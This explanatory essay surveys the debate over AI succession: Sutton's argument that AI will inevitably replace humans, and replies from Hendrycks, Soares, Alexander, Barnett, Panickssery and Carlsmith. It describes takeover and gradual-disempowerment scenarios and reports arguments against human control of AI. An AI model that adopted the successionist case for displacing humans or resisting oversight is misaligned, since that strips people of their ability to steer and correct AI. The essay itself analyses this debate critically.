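# How alignment and rationalist writers answer the case for AI succession

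## What does Sutton argue, and must AI succeed humanity?

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence will replace humans as the beings that hold most power and shape the future. Successionism is the view that this would be good, or at least that people should not resist it. Its best-known scientific advocate is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with his former supervisor Andrew Barto. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argues that AI methods that scale with computing power eventually far outperform methods that depend on knowledge researchers program in. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, calls the essay influential among researchers. Sutton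 still builds AI himself, and in July 2026 he left the company Keen to found his own lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

Most answers to successionism come from people who work on or write about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims and values their makers intend. Many publish on LessWrong, a forum about careful reasoning and the risks of advanced AI that was founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They often agree with Sutton that AI could far exceed human ability, but disagree about whether people have to accept the consequences and whether they should welcome them.

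Some successionists describe the wish to keep humans in charge of AI as speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. A related charge is carbon chauvinism, the belief that only biological minds matter morally. The famous case is a quarrel, usually dated to 2015, between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) quotes an account in which Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk later said that Page called him a speciesist. Page's answer mixes a forecast about where evolution is going with a judgement about what is worth caring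 about. Sutton makes both claims too, but separates them more clearly.

### What Sutton has said

Sutton presented the moral side of his view at a Toronto conference in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define the goals that AI must share. He thought humans and AIs could live side by side with different goals, as people already do, though he would not give that freedom to systems such as self-driving cars. He said it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as successors anyway. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage, said that history has virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. That claim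 is hard to defend, because humans have hunted many large animals to extinction.

In July 2023 Sutton gave a talk called "AI succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Park and Tegmark quote him calling succession inevitable, telling the audience to embrace and prepare for it, and asking why anyone would want greater beings "kept subservient to us". In the starkest lines they quote, AIs displace humans "from existence", and humans choose "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". Those lines closely match a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described future machines as humanity's "mind children", so Sutton was probably reading Moravec aloud. Sutton may well have agreed with the passage, but it is weaker evidence of his own position than his plain advice not to resist succession.

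He gave a more careful version in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview mostly about the limits of large language models. The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.
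4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Together, Sutton says, these make succession more or less inevitable, either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". A future run by people who had enhanced their own minds would therefore also count as succession. In July 2026, according to Sina News' *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026), Sutton suggested that people might one day rebuild human minds digitally after death, which would make the line between humanity and its successors even harder to draw. He also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so his argument up to this point is a forecast.

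Sutton has separate reasons for the pride. Humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he would count success as a triumph for science and the humanities. He then asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding them. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child but cannot explain how its intelligence works. In Sutton's account, the makers of a designed mind do understand it, so they can change it in ways and at speeds that replication does not allow. Designed minds could go on to design others. He ranks this as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He concludes that people can choose whether to regard AIs as part of humanity. They can see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them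 as foreign and be horrified, though Sutton found it curious that people could have a choice about something they feel so strongly about.

When Patel pressed him on whether humans should try to steer AI succession, Sutton warned against a "feeling of entitlement", the thought that humans were here first and should always have things their way. He would rather people worked towards their own local goals, such as those of their families, because groups that each insist on a particular global future will end up in conflict. But he said any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point.

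Sutton's other statements are consistent with this. In *The future of AI*, an undated lecture abstract, he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety", preferring decentralised cooperation. In September 2025 he told another Shanghai audience that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In July 2026 he criticised both excessive hype and excessive panic, and called the self-directed evolution of AI an irreversible trend, according to Yicai's *理查德·萨顿：经验驱动是下一代AI核心路线* (2026).

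### Testing the four steps

All four steps are empirical claims, and they are not equally secure.

Sutton is right that there is no unified authority today, but his argument also requires that people will never agree even on the narrow question of how far to develop AI. States that share no view of how to run the world have still agreed to ban biological weapons and to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI news, welcomes Sutton's advice to think carefully about which futures to steer towards, but he does not accept that a transition to AI dominance is the only option or that humans will always be unable to coordinate.

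If Mowshowitz is right, succession is not inevitable, but that does not make coordination likely. Some opponents of succession are nearly as pessimistic about it as Sutton. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how humans could lose influence bit by bit, cites a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In it, institutions hand control to AI because automated competitors work and trade faster, and humans never agree on when to slow down. Unlike Sutton, these writers see a danger to avert. Sutton opposes central control of AI, so his first step, the lack of a central authority, is partly a forecast and partly something he recommends.

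Few people in this debate doubt that researchers will eventually understand intelligence. Sutton puts the chance at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, as 金 (2026) reports in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. That gives people an even chance of having until 2040 or later to put rules in place. The four steps do not cover the possibility that engineers train a superhuman system without understanding how it works. AI could then take over without the transition from copying to understanding that Sutton thinks people should be proud of. Patel raised a version of this worry when he spoke of entities quickly gaining great power while people do not fully understand them.

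Game-playing programs offer some support for the idea that AI can progress beyond human level. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo could beat any human at the board game Go, and that its successor AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. Human ability was not a limit in that game. Whether researchers will keep going depends on whether anyone stops them, which is again a problem of coordination.

Sutton's argument depends most on the claim that the most intelligent beings gain power, but he defends this claim the least. It looks right when humans are compared with other animals, but much weaker among humans, since the most intelligent people do not run most countries, and wealth, numbers and institutions matter a great deal. Which comparison suits AI depends on how large the gap in intelligence between AI and humans becomes, and on whether AI systems seek power at all, which alignment research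 tries to influence.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, describes a mechanism that could make Sutton right. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), published a few months before the Shanghai talk, he argues that selection would push AIs to outcompete both humans and any AIs that depend heavily on humans. He wrote this as a warning, and he treats the outcome as something people can still affect. He proposes to counteract the pressure with better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions that restrain the systems. He admits that all of these have flaws and that no path to safety is guaranteed.

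### Would an inevitable succession be a good one?

Even if all four steps hold, it does not follow that anyone should welcome the result. The steps are predictions about what governments, researchers and machines will do, and concluding that the result would be good requires a further premise about value. Everyone dies, for example, but people still regard most deaths as bad and try to postpone them.

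*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* contains an early form of this objection. Hendrycks names Sutton among thinkers whose views he finds deeply alarming, and says that many of them seem to conflate evolution with progress and goodness. Evolution gave humans an appetite for sugar and fat that harms them once food is plentiful. It also produces arms races that cause suffering and waste resources, and it lets selfish individuals exploit generous ones. AIs under the same pressure could end up in perpetual conflict, so succession might go badly for them too. He also doesn't trust greater intelligence to bring greater kindness. To rely on that safely, moral truths would have to exist and be discoverable by reason, they would have to be good for humans when AIs applied them, and AIs would have to act on them. He calls it folly to bet humanity's future on all of this being true. He thinks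 even someone with cosmic ambitions has little reason to hurry, because each year of delay would mean at worst a few fewer colonised galaxies, while a botched transition could lose everything.

This argument works well against Page's remark about the next stage of evolution, but less well against what Sutton said in 2025. Sutton granted that succession could go badly, and his reasons for pride are about understanding and design rather than survival of the fittest.

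Patel's reply is harder to rebut because he accepts all four steps and their conclusion. Even if the successors were simply a later generation of humans, he said, the Nazis were human too, and people would be quite concerned about handing power to a generation of Nazis. So even if AIs count as our kin, that does not settle whether to trust them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls nation states or atom bombs, and that people's openness to change depends on how good they think the present is, which he considers "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change was proposed before supporting the Bolshevik Revolution.

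Patel then answered the charge of entitlement by comparing AI to children. He said it would be overbearing for parents to decide that their son will be president and their daughter a chief executive. But parents also try to raise children who are honest and refuse to take part in something harmful, and they do so without having settled what true morality is. Patel proposed the same modest goal for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought there were none, but didn't see that as an obstacle. Sutton did not dispute the comparison after that, but he added his condition about voluntary change and said that children will still come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

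By this stage the two are arguing about how much shaping is too much, a far smaller disagreement than "embrace it" and "resist it" suggest. Sutton has since moved closer to the parental picture, at least in how he talks about robots. In an interview published by 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing that aims to nurture robots until their minds mature and then guide them to join and serve human society.

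The voluntary condition is a bigger problem for Sutton's position than Patel's questions. Succession is not inevitable if people can refuse it, so the condition means something only if AIs will not gain power whatever people decide. It is also unclear who would enforce the condition in a world with no common authority. Sutton could answer that succession will consist of many small free choices, as people and firms hand over one task after another because the machines do it better. That answer is coherent, but free choices made under competitive pressure can add up to a result that nobody chose, as in Critch and Russell's scenario.

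There is also the question of what a belief in inevitability does to the people who hold it. Park and Tegmark, both physicists at MIT, built a game-theoretic model to study why people who worry about AI's current harms and people who worry about its future harms fail to unite. The model has two movements, one that wants to restrict AI to uses that augment people and another that wants no such limits. Each member of the restricting movement decides whether to pay a cost *c* to help unite it. Write *q₀* for the movement's chance of winning if it stays divided and *q₁* for its chance if it unites. Victory brings the member a benefit *b* in every later period, which at a discount rate *r* is worth *B* = *b*/(*eʳ* − 1) in total. Uniting is then worthwhile when

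(*q₁* − *q₀*) × *B* > *c*.

Someone who believes the other side is overwhelmingly strong will put both chances near zero, so the difference between them is also near zero and no sacrifice is worth making. Park and Tegmark call this defeatism, and they cite Sutton's statement in Shanghai that succession is inevitable as an example. They use the term collaborationism for cases where *b* is negative, meaning that a member would be better off if their own side lost, and they put Sutton's advice to embrace succession in this category.

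The model shows how predicting defeat can help cause it. It cannot show that the prediction is false, since a member may be right that the opposition is that strong. Park and Tegmark's evidence from the AI industry is also thin. They quote statements that would discourage resistance if people took them at face value, but they don't measure whether anyone did.

### Two kinds of successionism

The word "successionism" is newer than the view it names. Opponents of the view credit the word to Critch, the AI safety researcher whose scenario with Russell appears above, and distinguish two forms of successionism.

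Control successionism is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. In a mild form, this might only mean that societies will govern themselves differently once they have AIs that are harder to corrupt than officials, and many critics of succession would not object to that. In the strong form, humans should not make decisions about the world, or perhaps even about their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that a world with AIs and no humans could be as good as ours or better. It presupposes that AIs can be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake, and usually that they can have experiences.

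A person can hold one view without the other. Someone might believe that a civilisation of AIs could be as valuable as any human one and still want humans to decide whether to create it. Someone else might want AIs to govern simply because they would look after humans better. Sutton asked Patel how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future, which puts him near the control view. His position on the experiential view is less clear. The lines about bowing out suggest he may hold it, if they express his own opinion, but he did not tell Patel that a world without humans would be as good as this one.

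## Is it speciesist to want AI to share human values?

Many people who work on alignment also reject speciesism. They agree that a mind should not count for less because it runs on silicon or has strange values, but they think an AI built with current methods would probably ruin the future even by that standard. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument on LessWrong at the end of May 2023. He was not replying to Sutton's Shanghai talk, which came more than a month later. Soares and Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

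### Soares's argument

Soares would count it as a win if artificial or alien minds filled the universe and had their own sort of fun, even in ways he would struggle to understand. He fears a future with no fun or wonder for anyone.

Soares calls this concern for minds of every kind cosmopolitan, and says that it is itself a human value. He likes vanilla ice cream, for example, and does not mind whether an AI likes it too. But he also wants everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy, and aliens to get whatever satisfies them, and he wants AI to share that wish. He suspects that his critics think he is demanding an AI that likes vanilla, while he understands them to be predicting that any AI will automatically want everyone to enjoy their dessert.

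Soares argues that humans can wish other minds well without those minds wishing them well in return. In the first of his two parables, humans have spread to the stars and meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The humans are delighted to find other thinking beings, but the drones say they would rather kill the humans and take their resources, and will trade only because the humans are too strong. When the humans protest that surely all sentient creatures respect one another, the drones explain that only the queen is sentient and that this respect is a human notion. Soares concludes that cosmopolitan values "don't come free", so people who want an AI to care about other minds have to work out how to make it care.

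The second parable is about the hope that an AI's goals will at least be interesting. Two engineers are turning up the computing power on a system that predicts text. One doubts that the AI will be single-minded. The other points out that humans would look single-minded to a being that wanted only titanium cubes, because they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes. The hope is that the AI's goals may be complex too, and that complexity is valuable. The system then becomes superintelligent. It burns all life on Earth for fuel, destroys young alien civilisations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since the puppets never say the same thing twice, but nobody is watching them. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago.

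Soares argues that someone who respects all kinds of values can still insist on human ones, because a value can exist in human heads without being about humans, just as a citizen can sincerely oppose nationalism. Cosmopolitanism also doesn't mean averaging everyone's wishes. If the ant people were about to wipe out a gentler species, a cosmopolitan would protect the victims, and would not care about them any less as a compromise with the ants. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes this as a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", because people who want a diverse future cannot hand all power to a mind that would make everything the same. Soares and Yudkowsky might even welcome some minds that care nothing for variety, as long as those minds could not kill their neighbours.

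This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, because the standard Soares applies does not mention species. It gives much less reason to think AI would fail that standard. Soares stipulates that the puppet shows are empty, and he says in the post that he is stating his position rather than arguing for it. A reader could accept all of this and still expect AI to turn out well.

### Soares's estimates in 2022

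Soares had given more of his reasons in 2022. With his colleague Rob Bensinger, he sorted possible futures into seven classes, from strong utopia to strong dystopia, and asked how likely each class was under different kinds of mind. He put the four main scenarios in this order, from best to worst:

1. Humans have a superintelligence that does what they would ideally want.
2. Humans never build a superintelligence.
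3. A randomly chosen alien species shapes the future according to its own considered values.
4. A misaligned AI does so.

He guessed that the value of the future falls by a large factor at each step. In every scenario, he put the probability of strong dystopia, in which something deliberately works against human values, below half a percent. He stressed that all these numbers were rough and unstable.

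Soares's ranking is hard to explain as simple loyalty to humans. He wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Without it, he estimated an 80% chance that aliens or their machines would one day overpower humanity, with 50% for evolved aliens and 30% for misaligned alien AI. He didn't think silicon was inherently worse, but he ranked aliens well above misaligned AI because they would have evolved through processes more like those that shaped people, and so would be more likely to share some human concerns.

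He was much less sure that clever minds are conscious. He put odds of only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 on many advanced alien species being sentient, and allowed about one chance in four that his understanding of the matter contained huge mistakes. As an example of intelligence without experience, he imagined a time machine that tries a random series of actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips, and resets time if it is not. Such a machine would steer the world extremely well without thinking or feeling anything. The example shows that steering the world does not logically require experience, but it gives little guidance about whether real AI systems have experiences, because they build models of the world and make plans, as brains do, instead of endlessly retrying at random.

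### What would make a successor acceptable?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is open to AI successors and tries to say what would make them acceptable. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he imagines two futures. In one, AIs resemble smarter people, live alongside humans for a while, and then colonise the galaxy, with their own art, monuments and political squabbles. In the other, a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects the default outcome to lie between these two, and whether he could accept it depends on which features of each it has.

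Consciousness comes first on his list. If it vanished from the universe forever, he thinks everything of value might be lost. He hopes that any information processing good enough to outcompete humans would be conscious, but it's possible that only a few kinds are. He would also like the successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of the same model already run at once, and a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

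Alexander also wants AIs to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some science would survive under almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer would need to study physics to build better machines. Music is less likely to survive, because Alexander suspects that it is a by-product of how human brains happen to work. He also suspects that much other art comes from a drive to impress people. Intensive training towards a single goal could remove both music and this drive.

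Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors, but Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default. Surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period when humans working with AI outperform AI alone to end before merging becomes possible.

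Alexander would still object to an AI that met all these conditions if it replaced people by force. He imagines a fleet of aliens, with hopes and dreams of their own, coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources, and he bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He does not think this would be speciesist, just as it would not be racist for Native Americans to oppose English colonists who wanted to wipe them out. His objection is based on the right to life, liberty and property, so he would be most willing to accept successors that did not use force.

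Of these conditions, consciousness is the easiest to defend on impartial grounds, since most theories of what makes a life go well give it some role. A successionist could fairly object that art and individuality reflect human taste, and ask why a contented hive mind would be worth less than a nation. That objection doesn't apply to the ban on replacement by force, because the ban would protect humans and AIs equally.

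### Do successionists really expect paperclips?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, was one of the sharpest critics in the comments on Soares's post. He called the literal claim that cosmopolitan values do not come free trivially true. But he said that Soares either did not understand what Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson believe or chose not to engage with the important parts. He added that Hanson did not understand Soares's position either.

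Christiano then sketched their view as he understood it. In this view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and from a human perspective it would be better if human wishes decided the future. But people should not make enormous sacrifices for that, or keep AIs as servants forever. Humans would not accept such treatment if the positions were reversed, and they have benefited from earlier changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes have resisted. The paperclip example makes respect for AI values look foolish only because it assumes a sterile result, the same object repeated endlessly. If "paperclip" stood for something strange but rich, that respect would no longer look foolish.

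Christiano was describing this view and does not hold all of it himself. In the same discussion he said that an AI takeover would probably be a mistake even if it did not kill billions of people. In an earlier post he rejected the idea that people should be happy with whatever their AI descendants choose to do. He thought that idea came from comparing AIs to children, when comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. An "automated PepsiCo", for example, might spread through the universe maximising some strange equivalent of profit.

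Soares replied that he had written the post because people kept asking him why AI should have human values rather than other values. He guessed that many of them cared more about all minds flourishing than about any narrowly human wish, and he wanted to tell them he agreed. He said the egg timer was a caricature meant to show that complexity alone does not make a future good. That is a fair reply to anyone who values complexity for its own sake, but it does not answer someone who expects the AI's world to contain beings who enjoy it.

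The If Anyone Builds It supplement answers the worry about servitude better. Soares and Yudkowsky say that enslaving thinking machines would betray everything they hope for, and that locking civilisation into the values of this century would be "outright dystopian". They want humanity to wait to build superintelligence until people understand it far better. Their views on these points are close to those of the successionists in Christiano's sketch. The comparison with ancestors also supports succession less than it seems to, because each human generation inherited roughly the same kind of brain and grew up among the people it replaced. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would have a comparable inheritance.

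Christiano and Soares also disagree about whether an AI that took over would spare humans. Christiano thinks it could well care enough to spend a tiny share of its resources on them, while Soares expects any concern it had to take a form that wouldn't help them. Whether the AI would spare humans is a separate question from whether its own civilisation would be worth having.

### Barnett's case for unaligned AIs

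Matthew Barnett, who has since co-founded an AI company, makes the most detailed case that misaligned AIs could be valuable in their own right. He writes for effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them give great weight to the far future. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, compared three moral views:

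| What matters most | Is alignment work valuable? | Is a long delay valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the universe with happy beings | Uncertain, perhaps neutral | Not clearly |
| Preserving the human species | Yes | Yes |
| The lives of people alive now or soon | Yes | Much less, because delay also postpones benefits |

He finds the first and third views the most convincing, and the second unconvincing.

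If happy beings of any kind count equally, making AIs share human preferences helps only if it leads to more consciousness or happiness. Barnett doubts that it would. Humans and octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness therefore seems to have evolved more than once, in very different nervous systems. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a sophisticated AI could process information in the same way. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work, and sees no reason to rank their wish for a paperclip below a person's wish for a luxury watch.

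He also doubts that AIs will want anything as odd as paperclips. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and he expects its many ideas about what is worth having to shape their goals. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he said dozens of hours of testing had convinced him that GPT-4, then a leading model, was more ethical than a large fraction of humans. He compared giving AIs some control of the future to giving it to children who do not share all their parents' values.

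He also doesn't think humans would use the universe especially well. Few people are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible to exist. Humans deliberately create other conscious beings mostly to eat them. With aligned AI, he expects people to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families.

The weak point in Barnett's argument is one he grants: an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Good behavior in tests also doesn't prove that a system would behave well when nobody could stop it. But if Barnett is right about training data, the AI's concern for others would have come from human writing, so Soares's literal claim would still be true. The two would then disagree about how hard it is to pass on that concern. Another commenter on Soares's post made much the same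 point, accepting that cosmopolitan values probably don't arise automatically but finding it hard to rule out that they are easy to instill.

A comment on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* raises another objection to Barnett's comparison of how humans and AIs would spend their wealth. It argues that, from a utilitarian point of view, nearly all future value will come from beings who set out to create it, and very little as a by-product of ordinary economic activity. If so, a small group with the right aims could matter more than everyone else's consumption. We know that some humans have those aims, but not whether a misaligned AI would. Barnett replies that such an AI might well be more utilitarian than people are. That is possible, but the possibility alone gives little reason to expect it.

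Barnett does not welcome human extinction. In *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months*, he calls it a "devastating tragedy" and says only that it would not destroy all future value if an AI civilisation carried on. A commenter asked why we shouldn't pause to find out which traits make AIs cooperative and peaceful. Barnett answered that people might use the time badly, that enforcing a pause could require heavy surveillance, and that postponing medical advances by ten years might contribute to about a billion early deaths. His answer identifies possible harms of waiting but gives no evidence that AIs built in a hurry will be good successors.

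### Would AI successors last?

A 2026 LessWrong post argues that even someone with no preference for humans should oppose succession. It relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Life has been improving itself since it began and eventually produced human culture, whereas AI has improved mostly because people improved it. An AI able to destroy humanity might therefore stagnate or decay after doing so, and then all progress would end.

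The post illustrates this with "Ants 2.0", insects as clever as pigeons but without the instinct to dig nests, lay trails to food or care for their young. They would die out quickly, because their extra intelligence would not make up for the missing instincts. An AI might similarly lack the right balance between stability and change, so that it either never improved itself again or changed so recklessly that it broke down. One commenter suggested that AIs could keep some humans around to help them when they got stuck. The reply was that if the AI was stuck because of its own values, it would resist that help, and humans could help only if they were still in control.

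This argument is a useful warning against assuming that intelligence guarantees survival. But the Lindy effect is a crude guide here, because life has lasted for billions of years while most species have gone extinct. A superintelligent AI could also study the biology and history that the pigeon-brained ants cannot understand. The argument gives an impartial person a reason for caution while nobody knows whether AIs can sustain a civilisation. That reason would weaken if AIs ran one successfully for a long time alongside humans.

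### Disagreements about facts and about values

Soares and Barnett share more values than the word "speciesist" suggests. Both would welcome a future full of strange minds that live well, and they disagree mainly about whether misaligned AIs would create one. The answer depends on whether such AIs would be conscious, whether learning from human writing would make them care about others, and whether a single system could seize control. Barnett expects AIs to seek legal rights and trade with humans, whereas in Soares's parable of the two engineers, one AI takes everything. Experiments could help show what AIs care about, but consciousness is harder to study because there is no agreed test for it.

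Survey evidence also counts against the idea that people fear AI because they look down on non-biological minds. Replies to *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months* quote results from an effective altruism survey on whether most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. Respondents who rated AI risk a top priority were more likely to agree (37% agreed and 30% disagreed) than respondents overall (22% agreed and 47% disagreed). The respondents are not typical of the public, and someone could disagree simply because they expect few such minds to exist.

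Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Barnett is willing to give moral weight to satisfied preferences even when there may be no experience behind them, while Alexander thinks a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. Soares is less sure about consciousness than his puppet shows suggest. In 2022 he thought people might, on reflection, value an unconscious alien species with a fascinating culture. Barnett also gives more weight than many effective altruists to people alive now, which is partly why he objects to delay.

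One commenter rejected the principle that Soares shares with the successionists. He called himself a human-centric carbon chauvinist and asked why his selfish desires should matter less than his broad, inclusive ones. Soares addresses his argument to people who already care about every kind of mind, so it gives this commenter no reason to change his view.

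## How far may humans favour their own kind and control the future?

Nina Panickssery, who writes about AI on LessWrong, opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. Unlike Soares, she does not appeal to concern for every kind of mind. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists deny that this preference counts at all. The objection she hears most often is that it is arbitrary to define value in a way that requires biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but her argument does not depend on one.

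Panickssery accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation produces and endorses the next. She thinks humans evolved from chimps this way. For contrast, she imagines chimps that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The llamas may run it well, but the chimps have no descendants.

She cares more about descent than speed. She might accept a fast computer simulation in which her uploaded family lived and evolved for many generations, if it had no errors and everyone in it had a life as real as hers. Every generation would have to live in full, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce.

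The demand for endorsement is harder to meet than it sounds, because approval may not come before a change happens. Chimps did not approve of humans in advance, and one commenter on her post described fighting for months, when younger, against personal changes that they now fully endorse.

Another commenter objected that an inborn preference is not automatically a good one, since biology had also given the commenter a desire to hurt opponents, which they worked hard to suppress. Panickssery answers questions about justification by saying that she does not expect everyone to share her exact preferences. It would be odd to tell a stranger to prefer her family to his own. But she expects most people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and to want their species to continue. Someone else added that the urge to hurt opponents sabotages people's other goals, while a preference for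 one's own kind need not. The objector replied that it could, because they also wanted happiness and variety among minds, and a world full of humans might leave no room for sentient AIs.

Panickssery's answer justifies refusing to build successors. Parents may spend their money on their own children, but may not harm other people's children to benefit their own. If humans decide not to create AIs that would replace them, those AIs never exist and so cannot suffer from the decision. Favouring one's own kind is a much weaker excuse for mistreating AIs that already exist and have interests. Panickssery also needs to explain why a species is the right group to favour, since racists say they prefer their own kind too. The comparison with families helps only a little, because people love their relatives partly for the life they have shared.

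The blogger L Rudolf L recommends "a certain territoriality" as an antidote to successionism. He says people have a right to protect themselves and their part of the universe, to have goals without justifying them objectively, and to go on living and holding power even if someone "proved" that another arrangement would be better. Sutton would probably call this entitlement.

A commenter asked why the founders of AI companies shouldn't defend their businesses in the same way, or why an AI shouldn't claim the whole universe. If everyone simply pursues their own goals, companies will build powerful AI, and the AI will then take over.

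L Rudolf L could reply that a right to one's own territory does not include a right to anyone else's. A company that endangers the public would then be trespassing, and so would an AI that seizes the universe. But this reply requires rules about what belongs to whom, and humans would have to obey them too. The commenter also pointed out that humans could gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights.

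### Hanson's charge against people who fear AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up both problems in "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", a series of ten essays from 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Carlsmith's introduction names Yudkowsky, Hanson and the writer C. S. Lewis. It doesn't name Sutton, so the series is not a reply to him, although he shares Hanson's suspicion of people who want to control the future.

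Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as an alien "other". He says talk of powerful and very different AIs triggers a general fear of difference and a wish to control them, and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for this attitude. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, people fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both counts. If he is right, their extra fear of AIs is just loyalty to their own group.

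Hanson expects AIs to resemble humans, because companies will design them for jobs that humans do now, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued for this enough. An AI could do a human job without having human values, and laws that protect humans might stop working once AIs held most of the physical power. He also denies that all fear of difference is prejudice, since people have good reason to keep a neighbour who likes to murder people away from power.

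Carlsmith takes Hanson more seriously on how much humans themselves will change. Human values have changed enormously over history, and Hanson thinks competition, chance and economic growth drove this more than careful reasoning did. Even without AI, our descendants might want things we would find horrifying or pointless. He also makes the appeal to ancestors that Christiano described, saying that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not force later generations to be more Greek.

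Carlsmith replies that almost any creature would be glad that nobody made a different one in its place, even one that wanted as much suffering as possible. He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would approve if they understood how things had turned out. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have convinced him that it was wrong. If so, preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he doesn't think reasoning drove the change in values. If the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, it is hard to see why we should copy their restraint.

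Still, if Hanson is right about how values drift, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control their own descendants as well as AIs. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable and thinks alignment researchers should too.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had missed part of Hanson's case, that AIs might not unite against humans. The commenter argued that clever people could band together against everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as a group. Another commenter replied that unless many of the AIs were reliably aligned, the result could look much the same to humans even if the AIs didn't unite.

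### Deep atheism and the wish for control

Carlsmith traces the wish for control to an outlook he calls "deep atheism", with Yudkowsky as his main example. Ordinary atheists think that no good God stands behind the universe. Deep atheists also distrust intelligence, because they do not expect minds to agree about what matters as they get smarter. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith gave the example of a chess program, which can get better at chess without ever deciding to help the meek instead. An AI that cared only about paperclips could reflect on its values, but it would end up wondering which bent pieces of metal count as paperclips.

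Like Hendrycks, deep atheists do not trust competition to produce good results. Carlsmith also challenges the most extreme accelerationists, who side with whatever proves strongest. He asks whether they would still do so if the strongest force put people in prison camps, or was a mass of self-copying machines that ate their mothers. He thinks very few would.

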